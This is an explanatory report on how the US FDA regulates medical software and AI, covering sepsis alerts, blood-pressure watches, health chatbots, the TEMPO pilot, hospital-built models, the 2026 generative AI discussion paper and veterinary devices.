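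The software doesn't analyze images, and a nurse is a health care professional. But the FDA's guidance lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. The alarm is a specific diagnostic output, and the nurse is unlikely to have time to review the reasons behind it. The new policy on single recommendations doesn't exempt the software, because it still has to meet the fourth criterion. If the software tracks hourly pulse and oxygen readings, it also fails the first criterion.

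A less urgent version would be harder to classify. Each morning, the software might give doctors a list of patients whose results match published signs of infection, along with those results and possible next tests. This looks more like the decision support that Congress excluded, though doctors may still have to act quickly.

A company could also challenge the FDA's interpretation. The guidance isn't binding, and the four criteria don't mention alarms or urgency. The company could argue that a nurse who can see the abnormal results can review the basis for the alert. The FDA could reply that seeing the results is of little use without time to think about them. This argument seems stronger for an alarm than for a morning list.

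### A watch that estimates blood pressure

The lifestyle exclusion in the Cures Act covers only software unrelated to disease. In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA goes further, saying it does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they follow the device rules. This policy covers hardware as well as software, and some claims about disease, such as that a healthy diet "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that needs specific safety controls, such as lasers.

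Blood pressure has been the most disputed case. In July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, a warning letter about its Blood Pressure Insights feature. According to the National Law Review, the agency alleged that the feature needed clearance and cited the company's description of its insights as "medical grade". The FDA then said more broadly that products for estimating blood pressure are devices, because blood pressure is inherently linked to conditions such as hypertension. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) says the January 2026 guidance departs from that position.

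A watch can now show blood pressure without FDA review if the maker intends it only for wellness. The maker must not present it as a substitute for an FDA-authorized device, and the watch must not guide medical treatment. If it shows numbers like those a doctor would use, the maker has to validate them, for instance through its own tests. The watch may prompt users to see a health professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or label the reading abnormal.

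If a woman's systolic pressure (the upper number) is 150 but the watch shows 135, she might reasonably decide she doesn't need a checkup. The guidance sets no limit on the size of such errors, and the FDA does not examine the maker's tests before the watch is sold.

Without FDA clearance, a watch that correctly showed a woman's blood pressure as 150 could not also notify her that she might have hypertension. Apple needed clearance for its hypertension notifications because they are about a disease. A rival could show the number without review, even though the woman could look up what 150 means in a few seconds.

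Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that people want direct access to information about their health, and that AI could reduce medical spending. It cites an estimate that widespread AI adoption could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. But that estimate covers AI across health care, so it doesn't show how much people would save by using unreviewed watches. Some users might also pay for extra appointments after false readings.

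The argument about access is stronger. Many people never measure their blood pressure, and even a rough estimate could lead some of them to get a proper test. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm from false reassurance depends on the watches' accuracy, which the new policy does not require makers to publish.

Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) calls the guidance largely a win for industry but says it raises as many questions as it answers. One question is how the guidance applies to AI that interprets the readings. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address such features. If an AI coach in the watch's app told the woman that her readings suggested hypertension, the product would probably lose its wellness status, because the FDA considers the app's interface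 as well as its advertising.

### A chatbot answering a worried parent

The decision-support exclusion covers only software that makes recommendations to health professionals, so it cannot apply to a chatbot that advises a father whether his daughter's fever and rash can wait until morning. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition, though its other policies may still leave some low-risk tools unregulated.

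A chatbot is a device if the company advertises it as a way to find out what is wrong with a sick child, but it probably falls under the lifestyle exclusion if it only helps parents plan bedtimes and healthy meals.

It is uncertain whether a general-purpose chatbot that also answers medical questions counts as a device. Even if its maker never advertised it for diagnosis and most conversations are about other subjects, the FDA could cite features made for health questions, or training meant to improve the medical answers, as evidence of its intended use. The maker could reply that an encyclopedia also has articles about rashes and is not a device.

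Reason notes that people can already upload their laboratory results to ChatGPT. Many parents may therefore be getting this kind of advice before anyone has settled whether the product is a device. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, but the father's chatbot would first have to count as a medical device.

### TEMPO: using a device before the FDA reviews it

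The FDA usually exercises enforcement discretion for whole categories of products. But in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), it does so for individual companies, which must then collect data on their devices.

The pilot is linked to ACCESS, a 10-year payment model in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. ACCESS began in July 2026 and makes recurring payments to health care providers for managing chronic conditions. The amount depends on whether patients' health improves. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, providers can use devices in TEMPO for this care before the FDA has authorized them.

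According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company has to be based in the United States and have a finished device, or one that is nearly ready. The FDA must not already have authorized the device for the proposed use. Clinicians have to supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potentially serious risk. It also has to be for a condition in one of four areas:

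- early cardio-kidney-metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes
- more advanced ones, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease
- chronic muscle, bone or joint pain
- depression or anxiety

The company can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorization, and can ask for relief from the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and research ethics boards. The FDA decides separately for each device. It generally expects companies to keep a proper quality system, but they can ask for exceptions there too. Under ACCESS, providers still need patients' consent, and must tell them that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data.

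In return, the FDA expects companies to have a plan for monitoring the device in use, with performance goals for patient outcomes and a method for analyzing the results. Companies should also propose regular reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks. They are eventually supposed to use the data to apply for a 510(k) or another authorization. The pilot does not allow them to sell the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS.

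The FDA plans to accept up to about ten companies in each area, or about 40 in total. It announced the first, Dexcom, on July 22, 2026. Four had signed on by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

| Company | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI advice; helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
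| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Provides talking therapy for depression or anxiety by phone, with an AI voice |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults being treated for depression or anxiety through a phone app |

Cadence announced its selection, and Limbic's chief executive discussed his company's place in the pilot in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. MedTech Dive describes Limbic as based in London. Limbic could qualify through a US company, because the FDA asks for a domestic legal entity with a US tax number and records stored in the United States.

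Limbic's therapy sessions last 20 minutes. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These limits reduce the risk, but they depend on someone identifying those patients before they start and noticing if their condition changes.

The companies had some evidence before they joined. Limbic says it gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. MedTech Dive reports that an analysis of more than 23,000 people who used Cadence's software found that their blood pressure fell by an average of 7/5 mm Hg after 30 weeks.

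That average alone does not show how much the software helped. Patients often begin treatment after an unusually high reading, so their next reading would tend to be lower even without treatment. Ordinary care with the same drugs would also reduce their blood pressure. To measure the software's effect, Cadence would need to compare its patients with similar people who did not use the software.

The data from TEMPO could have the same weakness. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA has strongly preferred prospective trials aimed at a specific outcome, so it's unclear whether data from the pilot will be enough for authorization. In *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA states that it has not yet evaluated whether these devices are effective for their uses in the pilot.

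In its December 2025 notice, the FDA did not say how long a device could stay in TEMPO or what would happen to patients' care if the device had to leave. A deadline for each company's application would help, because a company that can already earn money through Medicare has less reason to hurry. The outcome-based payments give providers a reason to stop using a product that clearly fails, but rare harms may still go undetected.

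### Device types that are exempt from the 510(k)

The FDA exempts some entire types of devices from premarket review, including most class I devices and some class II devices. Harrison.ai wanted this exemption for later radiology products from companies that already had a clearance.

An exempt device must still meet the general controls and any special controls for its type, so the FDA can inspect the company and act against false claims. If Congress had excluded the software, the FDA could not do this under device law.

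The FDA's list of AI devices covers those the agency has authorized. Exempt devices don't need authorization, so the list can't show how many of them use AI.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

A university hospital might train its own model to find brain bleeds on CT scans. Because the model analyzes images, it cannot qualify as the kind of decision support software that is excluded from FDA device regulation. A company that sold the same software would need FDA clearance.

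It is less clear whether a hospital that builds its own model must submit a 510(k). Federal law excuses licensed practitioners from registration, and therefore from the 510(k), if they make a device solely for use in their own practice. A radiologist who writes a program for her own patients fits this description fairly well. A hospital whose engineers build a model for 40 radiologists is a harder case. If the hospital sold the model to others, it would be acting much more like an ordinary manufacturer.

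Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarizes his 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS they supported the plan.

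Two practical reasons support a middle course. A hospital can test a model on the kinds of patients and scanners it will be used with, and compare the results with later diagnoses. The hospital may also want to retrain the model whenever it buys a new scanner, which would be slow if each version needed a 510(k).

But the people who built the model may also decide whether it is good enough. If the model misses a bleed, the usual reporting system works poorly, because the hospital would be reporting the injury to itself. Separate rules could require someone outside the development team to check the model before doctors use it, and require the hospital to report serious failures to an outside body.

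Rules for academic centers would still leave out smaller hospitals that build their own models or adapt someone else's. These hospitals may have fewer specialists to test the software and fewer patients to test it on. If a university hospital gave them its brain-bleed model for free, they would still need to test it again, because their scanners and patients might differ from those in the original tests.

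## Can this system handle generative AI?

The FDA can review generative AI under its current rules when the maker limits the model to a narrow task. UpDoc, for example, used a language model for the conversation and a fixed algorithm to calculate the insulin dose. Review is much harder when the text the model writes is the medical product. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with ideas for testing such devices, and it plans to draft guidance.

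### Why free text is hard to test

Scaida, the triage software for brain bleeds, gives one of two answers for each head scan, so its maker could count how often the software agreed with a panel. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as writing that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI.

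Suppose instead that a company makes software that drafts the radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. The software might also use the patient's earlier reports and a note from the emergency department, so the company could never test every combination of inputs.

The software might also write a different report each time it received the same X-ray, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The FDA's older distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms does not cover this well, since the reports can differ even when nobody has changed the model.

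Nor is there a single right report. Two good radiologists would word their reports differently and might mention different minor findings. The way the company counts errors therefore matters a great deal. If a report makes ten separate statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole report is right is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The company could report either 98% or 82% accuracy from the same test. Neither figure would show whether the errors were harmless, such as leaving out an old rib fracture, or dangerous, such as putting a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

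Finally, the company may have built its product on someone else's foundation model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device makers may know little about how the model's developer trained it or when the developer will change it.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, after two public meetings of its digital health advisers. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The agency also left open whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas. A company that applies now must still meet the usual requirements for a 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval.

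The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how much the software does by itself. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions on it:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart problems
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
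- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. The FDA's examples, most of them from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), show how the two axes combine.

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives information | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
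| Software acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA looks at what the output does rather than how the maker words it. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. A chatbot can also become more directive during a conversation, such as by starting with general facts about fever and ending with a dose, so the agency is considering judging whole conversations.

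For software that decides who needs urgent care, the FDA would count both missed emergencies and false alarms. A chatbot that sent every feverish child to the emergency department would never miss meningitis in those children, but it would frighten many families unnecessarily and crowd the waiting room.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three gaps in the grid: it does not establish whether a function is a device, how its cells correspond to device classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each cell requires. A company can therefore use the grid to work out that its product is risky, but not how much evidence it must provide.

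### Where would a drafted X-ray report fall?

The chest X-ray software analyzes an image, so it is a device. Its place on the grid depends on how the hospital uses it.

If a radiologist reads every X-ray and corrects the software's draft report before signing it, the software gives information. The software directs care if the draft says "recommend CT today" instead of only describing a shadow on the lung. If the hospital sent the draft straight to the emergency doctor as the final report, the software would be making the diagnosis, which the FDA treats as taking action.

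The possible harm is serious in either case. A chest X-ray can show anything from a healed fracture to a collapsed lung that needs treatment within minutes, and the maker cannot know in advance which a patient will have. The FDA is also considering whether software is riskier when generalists use it. An emergency doctor working alone at night is less likely than a radiologist to notice that the draft is wrong.

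A high position on the grid would not by itself decide the route to market. The maker could look for a predicate among existing chest X-ray programs, but the FDA would have to accept that a program that drafts a whole report has the same intended use as one that marks particular findings. If it did not, the most likely route would be a De Novo request.

### An exam with ten parts

The FDA's main idea for testing before sale is a "competency-based" approach, modeled loosely on how doctors train and qualify. Medical schools cannot test students on every patient they might meet, so they examine a range of skills and then supervise their work. A device would similarly go through benchmarking (large-scale testing outside patient care) and then clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions.

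The company would test the finished product, not just its foundation model. Innolitics lists the ten elements of the benchmarking, and a company would use those that suit its device. The examples in the last column are illustrations for the X-ray software and do not come from the FDA.

| Element | What testers would look for | Example for X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Urgent problems escalated in time, without too many false alarms | Does the draft begin with the collapsed lung or bury it? |
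| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests | Does it reject a knee X-ray but accept a slightly blurred chest X-ray? |
| Expressing uncertainty | No false confidence | Does it express doubt about a shadow on which experts disagree? |
| Clinical knowledge | Advice that matches current guidelines | Does it suggest the right follow-up scan? |
| Gathering and analyzing information | No settling on an answer too early | After finding pneumonia, does it still find the small nodule? |
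| Numbers and measurements | Correct doses, units and values | Does it ever turn a 9 mm nodule into a 9 cm one? |
| Communication | Clear wording that does not encourage blind trust | Can the radiologist see which statements need checking? |
| Reliability | Consistent results over repeated runs and rewordings | Do ten drafts of one X-ray all mention the collapsed lung? |
| Patient groups | Similar performance across groups | Is it as accurate for women as for men? |
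| Multistep actions | Safe planning, with human approval before irreversible steps | If it can order a CT scan, does it ask first? |

The reliability test would catch a problem that an ordinary accuracy test could miss. If the software mentioned the collapsed lung in only nine of ten drafts, a company that ran each X-ray once would probably count that case as a success.

Before anyone can score the drafts, the company has to define an adequate report. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA does not discuss how makers of generative devices should write the design requirements that their pass marks depend on. For example, a company that doesn't require reports to mention every healed fracture will get a better score than one that does, even if their software is identical.

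The FDA is also considering whether qualified outside organizations could run some of the tests or maintain the data. A common test would let hospitals compare products, which they can rarely do from today's public summaries. But if the test questions became public, developers might train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would raise scores without improving care.

### Five ways to confirm the result

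Good exam scores may not predict how a device performs in a hospital. The FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigor and patient exposure. For the X-ray software, they might work like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the software drafts reports for stored X-rays of real patients, and experts check them.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the software drafts a report for each new X-ray in a working hospital, but nobody treating the patient sees it.
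3. **Standardized patient interactions:** trained actors play patients. This suits a chatbot but would add little here, because the software does not talk to patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** radiologists judge drafts from real cases, possibly without knowing whether a person or the software wrote them.
5. **Prospective study:** radiologists use the drafts in practice, perhaps on randomly chosen days, and researchers compare the signed reports.

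The FDA does not think every device would need the fifth. Shadow deployment is attractive because it uses current patients and cannot harm them. But it has a serious gap for this product, because it can't test how radiologists react to the drafts.

Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and radiologists catch 80% of those errors. Then 1% of signed reports contain a serious error from the draft. If the drafts read so well that radiologists relax and catch only 40%, that rises to 3%. A shadow test would give the same result in both cases. So when radiologists are supposed to correct the drafts, the company should have to test radiologists and software together, as makers of detection software already do.

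### What counts as good enough?

Because there is no single correct report, the FDA suggests comparing a device with clinicians, either the consensus of a qualified panel or a "median clinician in practice".

Suppose a panel agrees on the important findings in 1,000 X-rays. The median radiologist's reports match the panel on 900, and the software's reports match on 910. The software does slightly better, but 90 of its reports are still wrong by the panel's standard.

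Matching the median would be a reasonable minimum for many tasks, but the kind of error matters too. Radiologists tend to miss faint findings, while a language model might describe a pacemaker that is not there, so the two could have equal scores but pose different risks to patients.

Grading thousands of reports by hand is expensive. The FDA has raised the possibility of using another language model instead, provided it meets the same standard of independence as a human expert. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, favors the idea and suggests that experts could grade 1,000 reports, from which a model could learn to grade the other 9,000.

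Even a good grader can give misleading results when errors are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports contain a serious error, and the grader is right 95% of the time about both good and bad reports. It would flag 190 of the bad reports and 490 of the good ones:

190 + 490 = 680, or 6.8%

The true error rate is 2%, so the grader would make the software look more than three times as bad as it is. A more lenient grader could make it look much better. Radiologists could correct most of the grader's mistakes by reading the 680 flagged reports, which would take a small fraction of the work of reading every report. They should also read a sample of the unflagged reports to estimate how many bad ones the grader missed.

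### When another company owns the model

A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model may be unable to answer an FDA reviewer's questions about the model. To solve this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could refer to that information with the developer's permission.

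According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's architecture, the source of its training data, its known failures, its results in different patient groups and the developer's promises about updates. One file could serve many products. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares the arrangement to the FDA's practice for drugs, in which a manufacturer of gel capsules can show the agency its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company.

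The file would not authorize the model for medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The FDA acknowledges that developers have little reason to take part. A large AI company may earn very little from medical devices and might not want to share its training details with a regulator. Device makers could press for a file as a condition of buying, but a small company has little influence over a large supplier.

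The file would also offer little protection against unexpected changes unless the developer kept its promises. Suppose the developer tightens the model's safety filter so that it avoids describing injuries to children. The X-ray software might then stop mentioning broken ribs in reports on children, even though the device maker changed nothing. The maker could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model, or by rerunning a standard set of X-rays every night and comparing the results.

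The FDA could use predetermined change control plans for planned updates, with the original exam as a baseline. But such a plan is hard to write for changes that another company will choose.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterward?

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterward. The maker could repeat the exam at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

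The best argument for the trade is that rare errors appear only in very large samples. If software makes no serious errors in *n* independent reports, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Reports without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

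Few start-ups could pay experts to check 30,000 reports before earning any money. Innolitics argues that premarket studies can bankrupt companies and cover only one version of the software, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is sold. The firm's clients would benefit from the change, but the statistical point is correct.

Small samples also limit monitoring at a single hospital, and would have done so under Harrison.ai's petition. If the rate of serious errors rose from 1% to 3%, clinicians reviewing 50 of a hospital's reports each month would still find none in about one month out of five.

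The trade therefore makes sense for rare errors, if hospitals pool their data and someone can make the company act on the results. It makes much less sense for common errors, which a company can find by testing on a few hundred stored X-rays before any patient is at risk.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. The agency has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on premarket approvals and De Novo requests, but in her experience it has been reluctant to make such trades. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority, while the ideas for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes.

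### What the comments ask for

The comment period closed on October 19. It drew more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely (RAPS, *GenAI*). The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

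This is true of the model and its design, which a hospital cannot inspect, but less true of how staff use the product. If a hospital told its radiologists to sign 40% more reports a day because the software drafts them, the maker could not see how carefully they were reading. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly. In her experience, vendors do not always do their part.

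The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes for thinking about risk but opposes making the grid a new classification system. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe the same product differently. It also worries that a small change in a product's position on the grid could greatly increase the requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

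The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may not recognize a wrong answer. The Chamber objects to presuming that it is riskier. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends that a patient change a drug immediately. That distinction is sensible, but the FDA's concern still applies to the second tool, because no professional would check its advice before the patient acted on it.

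Before the paper came out, device makers and radiologists had disagreed about whether the FDA's current frameworks were sufficient for generative AI. The trade group AdvaMed (2024) wrote that they were, and that the FDA could adapt change plans to generative AI. The American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

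Some patient advocates want the FDA to look beyond medical products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even if companies do not market them for health.

### Does testing competence amount to licensing a doctor?

US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion among regulators.

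The objection has some basis in the FDA's sources. According to Innolitics, the paper cites a 2026 *JAMA* proposal for licensing medical AI. The FDA says its approach is only broadly inspired by the training of clinicians and that it would adapt the approach to device law.

The objection is weak for the X-ray software because a medical license lets a doctor do many kinds of work, whereas an FDA clearance would cover one intended use. The ten-part exam would be another way to collect evidence that the software works as intended. Lenz similarly writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do.

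The objection is stronger for software that would diagnose and prescribe across many conditions without supervision, because its intended use would look much like a doctor's job. The FDA might find the software safe and effective, but a state could still question whether its laws allow anything other than a licensed person to prescribe. Congress or the states might have to settle that question.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would rather have companies show how well a device performs each task and where it fails. The FDA could accept this without giving up much, since most of the ten elements are already specific enough to test as tasks.

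### What is waiting for a decision

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a device with generative AI. That statement is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement about its insulin app. The department may not count a product as a generative AI device if the language model handles only the conversation.

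Several companies have a breakthrough designation, which gives them more contact with reviewers and priority review but does not let them sell the product. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have one for features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Harrison.ai announced one for report-drafting software in November. Modella AI has one for a tool that analyzes pathology images together with clinical data.

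Other companies are avoiding device review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many are building administrative tools instead until the FDA explains what it will require, because no one really wants to go first.

On October 1, the FDA put draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for fiscal 2027. According to Taylor, it was the only new draft on the agency's priority lists. The public could comment on those priorities until November 30. Covington had warned in August that formal policy could take months or years. After the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on changing algorithms, the main guidance documents took several years. The agency authorized the first change plans in 2020, long before it finished writing the rules for them.

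If the FDA granted a De Novo request for one of the report-drafting products, the special controls would likewise bind later makers of such software, even if the agency had not yet published guidance on generative AI.

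## What changes in law when the same tool is used on animals?

A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays needs FDA clearance if the patients are people, but if they are dogs, it can sell the software without telling the agency. In both cases the software is a device, and selling it with false labeling is illegal. But the FDA has far fewer ways to find out about a bad animal device, and fewer ways to deal with one.

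### One program, two markets

Suppose the program marks enlarged hearts and possible tumors on chest X-rays. The table compares the company's legal position if it sells the program only for people or only for dogs.

| | For people | For dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | 510(k), with evidence that readers improve | Nothing to submit |
| Registration and listing | Registers every year and lists the product | Neither |
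| Quality system | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reports of harm | Must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No duty to report |
| Labeling | Truthful, with adequate directions and whatever the special controls add | Truthful, with adequate directions for each species |
| Significant changes | New 510(k) or an authorized change plan | Nothing to submit |
| FDA powers against a bad product | Seizure, injunction and prosecution, plus orders to warn users, refund buyers or recall the product | Seizure, injunction and prosecution |

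The FDA leaves it to the maker to ensure that an animal device is safe, effective and properly labeled. Veterinarians and owners can report a problem to the FDA on Form 1932a, but nobody has to. If ten clinics complain to the company about missed tumors, the company doesn't have to tell the FDA.

Nobody knows how many animal devices are on sale, because makers don't list their products. In the master's thesis *Analysis of Variability in Regulatory Requirements for Product Approval*, Thompson (2013), a quality specialist in the animal health industry, found 133,707 510(k)s in the FDA's database of human devices but no comparable figure for animal devices.

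The rules for human and animal devices are most alike on labeling. According to the FDA's *CPG Sec. 607.100* (1980), a policy guide for the agency's staff, the labeling of an animal device violates the law if it doesn't name the target species or give adequate directions for each group of animals. The guide notes that a device may work differently depending on an animal's age, sex, weight or size. A veterinarian couldn't tell from a label that said only "for small animals" whether the program works on cats. But the guide does not require the company to test the program on cats before naming them on the label.

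### Why animal devices have no premarket review

The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covered devices for people and animals alike, and neither kind needed approval before sale. Congress created premarket review in 1976 only for human devices, so the law still treats animal devices roughly as it treated human devices before then. Section 513, which sets up classes I, II and III, is headed "Classification of Devices Intended for Human Use" in the FDA's copy of the Act. A program for dogs therefore has no class and so can't have special controls. The quality system rules are also based on a provision for human devices, which the U.S. Code titles "General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use."

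The FDA's *CPG Sec. 655.100 Devices for Use in Animals* (1980, revised 1987) confirms that animal devices need no clearance before sale. Under the guide, staff who suspect that a device is hazardous, adulterated or misbranded can refer it to the Center for Veterinary Medicine and recommend action.

The American Association of Veterinary State Boards (AAVSB), whose members license veterinarians, goes further than the FDA's own wording. Its *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025) states that the FDA has no legal authority to require premarket notification for animal devices. The text of the Act supports this reading. The FDA could tighten its policy on wellness watches without a new law, but it would probably need one to require a 510(k) for the dog program.

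### What could the FDA do about a false accuracy claim?

Suppose the company promises on its website that the program detects 95% of enlarged hearts in dogs, but a veterinary school finds that it detects only 75%.

The program would be misbranded because its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular", the standard in the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*. A device is also misbranded if it lacks adequate directions or necessary warnings, or if using it as the labeling recommends is dangerous to health. Venable's *The Veterinary Device Advantage* (2026), the law firm's account of its own webinar, advises companies that websites, testimonials and marketing materials count as labeling.

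The program would arguably be adulterated too. Under the U.S. Code, a product is adulterated if its quality falls below what its maker represents, even if it is not contaminated. Selling an adulterated or misbranded device across state lines is illegal, and that ban is not limited to devices for people.

Most cases would be less clear. The company might have tested the program on 40 dogs with enlarged hearts, nearly all of them large breeds, and the program might have detected 38. The 95% figure would then correctly report the test result, with a confidence interval from about 83% to 99%, even if the program does much worse on Chihuahuas. Under section 201(n) of the Act, labeling can be misleading because of what it leaves out, so the FDA could still object. But it would need evidence about small dogs, and the company has no duty to collect any.

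If the company published no figure, the FDA would have no false number to cite. A promise that the software "supports confident decisions" is too vague to disprove easily. A company that tests its product and publishes the results therefore takes on more legal risk than one that does neither, which gives companies a reason not to test or publish.

The FDA's remedies are also weaker. The U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* lets the agency order a company to warn health professionals, refund buyers or recall a product, but each of these powers covers only "a device intended for human use". If 500 clinics were using the faulty dog program, the FDA could ask the company to warn them, but if the company refused, the government would have to go to court. Seizure would achieve little against a program that runs on the company's own servers, so an injunction would be more practical.

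### Has the FDA acted against veterinary software?

There seems to be no publicly known case of the FDA taking action against veterinary AI software. The FDA's *Compliance & Enforcement* page for animal products is mostly about drugs. *Is FDA Man's Best Friend's Best Friend?* (Snow and Koblitz, 2025) notes that the Center for Veterinary Medicine made public only 22 warning letters in 2024. Six of those went to online sellers of unapproved seizure treatments for dogs and cats. In June 2026, the FDA sent a letter to a Kentucky company about unapproved animal drugs and poor manufacturing (FDA, 2026).

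Thompson cites FDA inspections, safety alerts and warning letters involving makers of other animal devices. Some of the letters relied on the quality system rules. Because those rules cover human devices, a letter based on them would be easier for the agency to defend if the company also made products for people.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that the software works well. Venable describes the FDA's involvement with animal devices as reactive, prompted by complaints, inspections or adverse events. A missed tumor in a dog rarely leads to any of these. The owner may never learn that the X-ray showed the tumor, and the clinic has no obligation to tell the FDA.

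### Human software, cattle and X-ray machines

If the FDA has cleared a program for people, it is generally legal for a veterinarian to use it on a dog, because the FDA gives veterinarians the same freedom as doctors to use devices off-label. The 1994 law that sets conditions for using drugs off-label in animals does not apply to devices. But the AAVSB warns that the FDA's review of a human device would not have covered its use in animals. A company that advertised its human program to veterinary clinics as "FDA cleared" could therefore mislead them, even though the claim was true.

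With food-producing animals, however, a veterinarian may not use a device off-label in a way that adulterates the meat or milk. This restriction matters more for devices that can leave material in the animal, such as the metal syringe tips Thompson mentions, than for software. If the program wrongly found pneumonia in a calf and the veterinarian prescribed an antibiotic, the rules on drug residues would apply to the antibiotic.

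Machines that emit radiation must meet federal radiation rules, whatever the species of the patient. The Center for Devices and Radiological Health enforces these rules, and the FDA gives an MRI scanner for animals as an example. The rules mainly protect the people in the room. The text on GovInfo lets a manufacturer ask to be excused from notifying buyers of a defect if the defect creates no significant risk of injury "to any person". A veterinary clinic could therefore buy an X-ray machine that must meet federal standards and connect it to a program that no regulator has examined.

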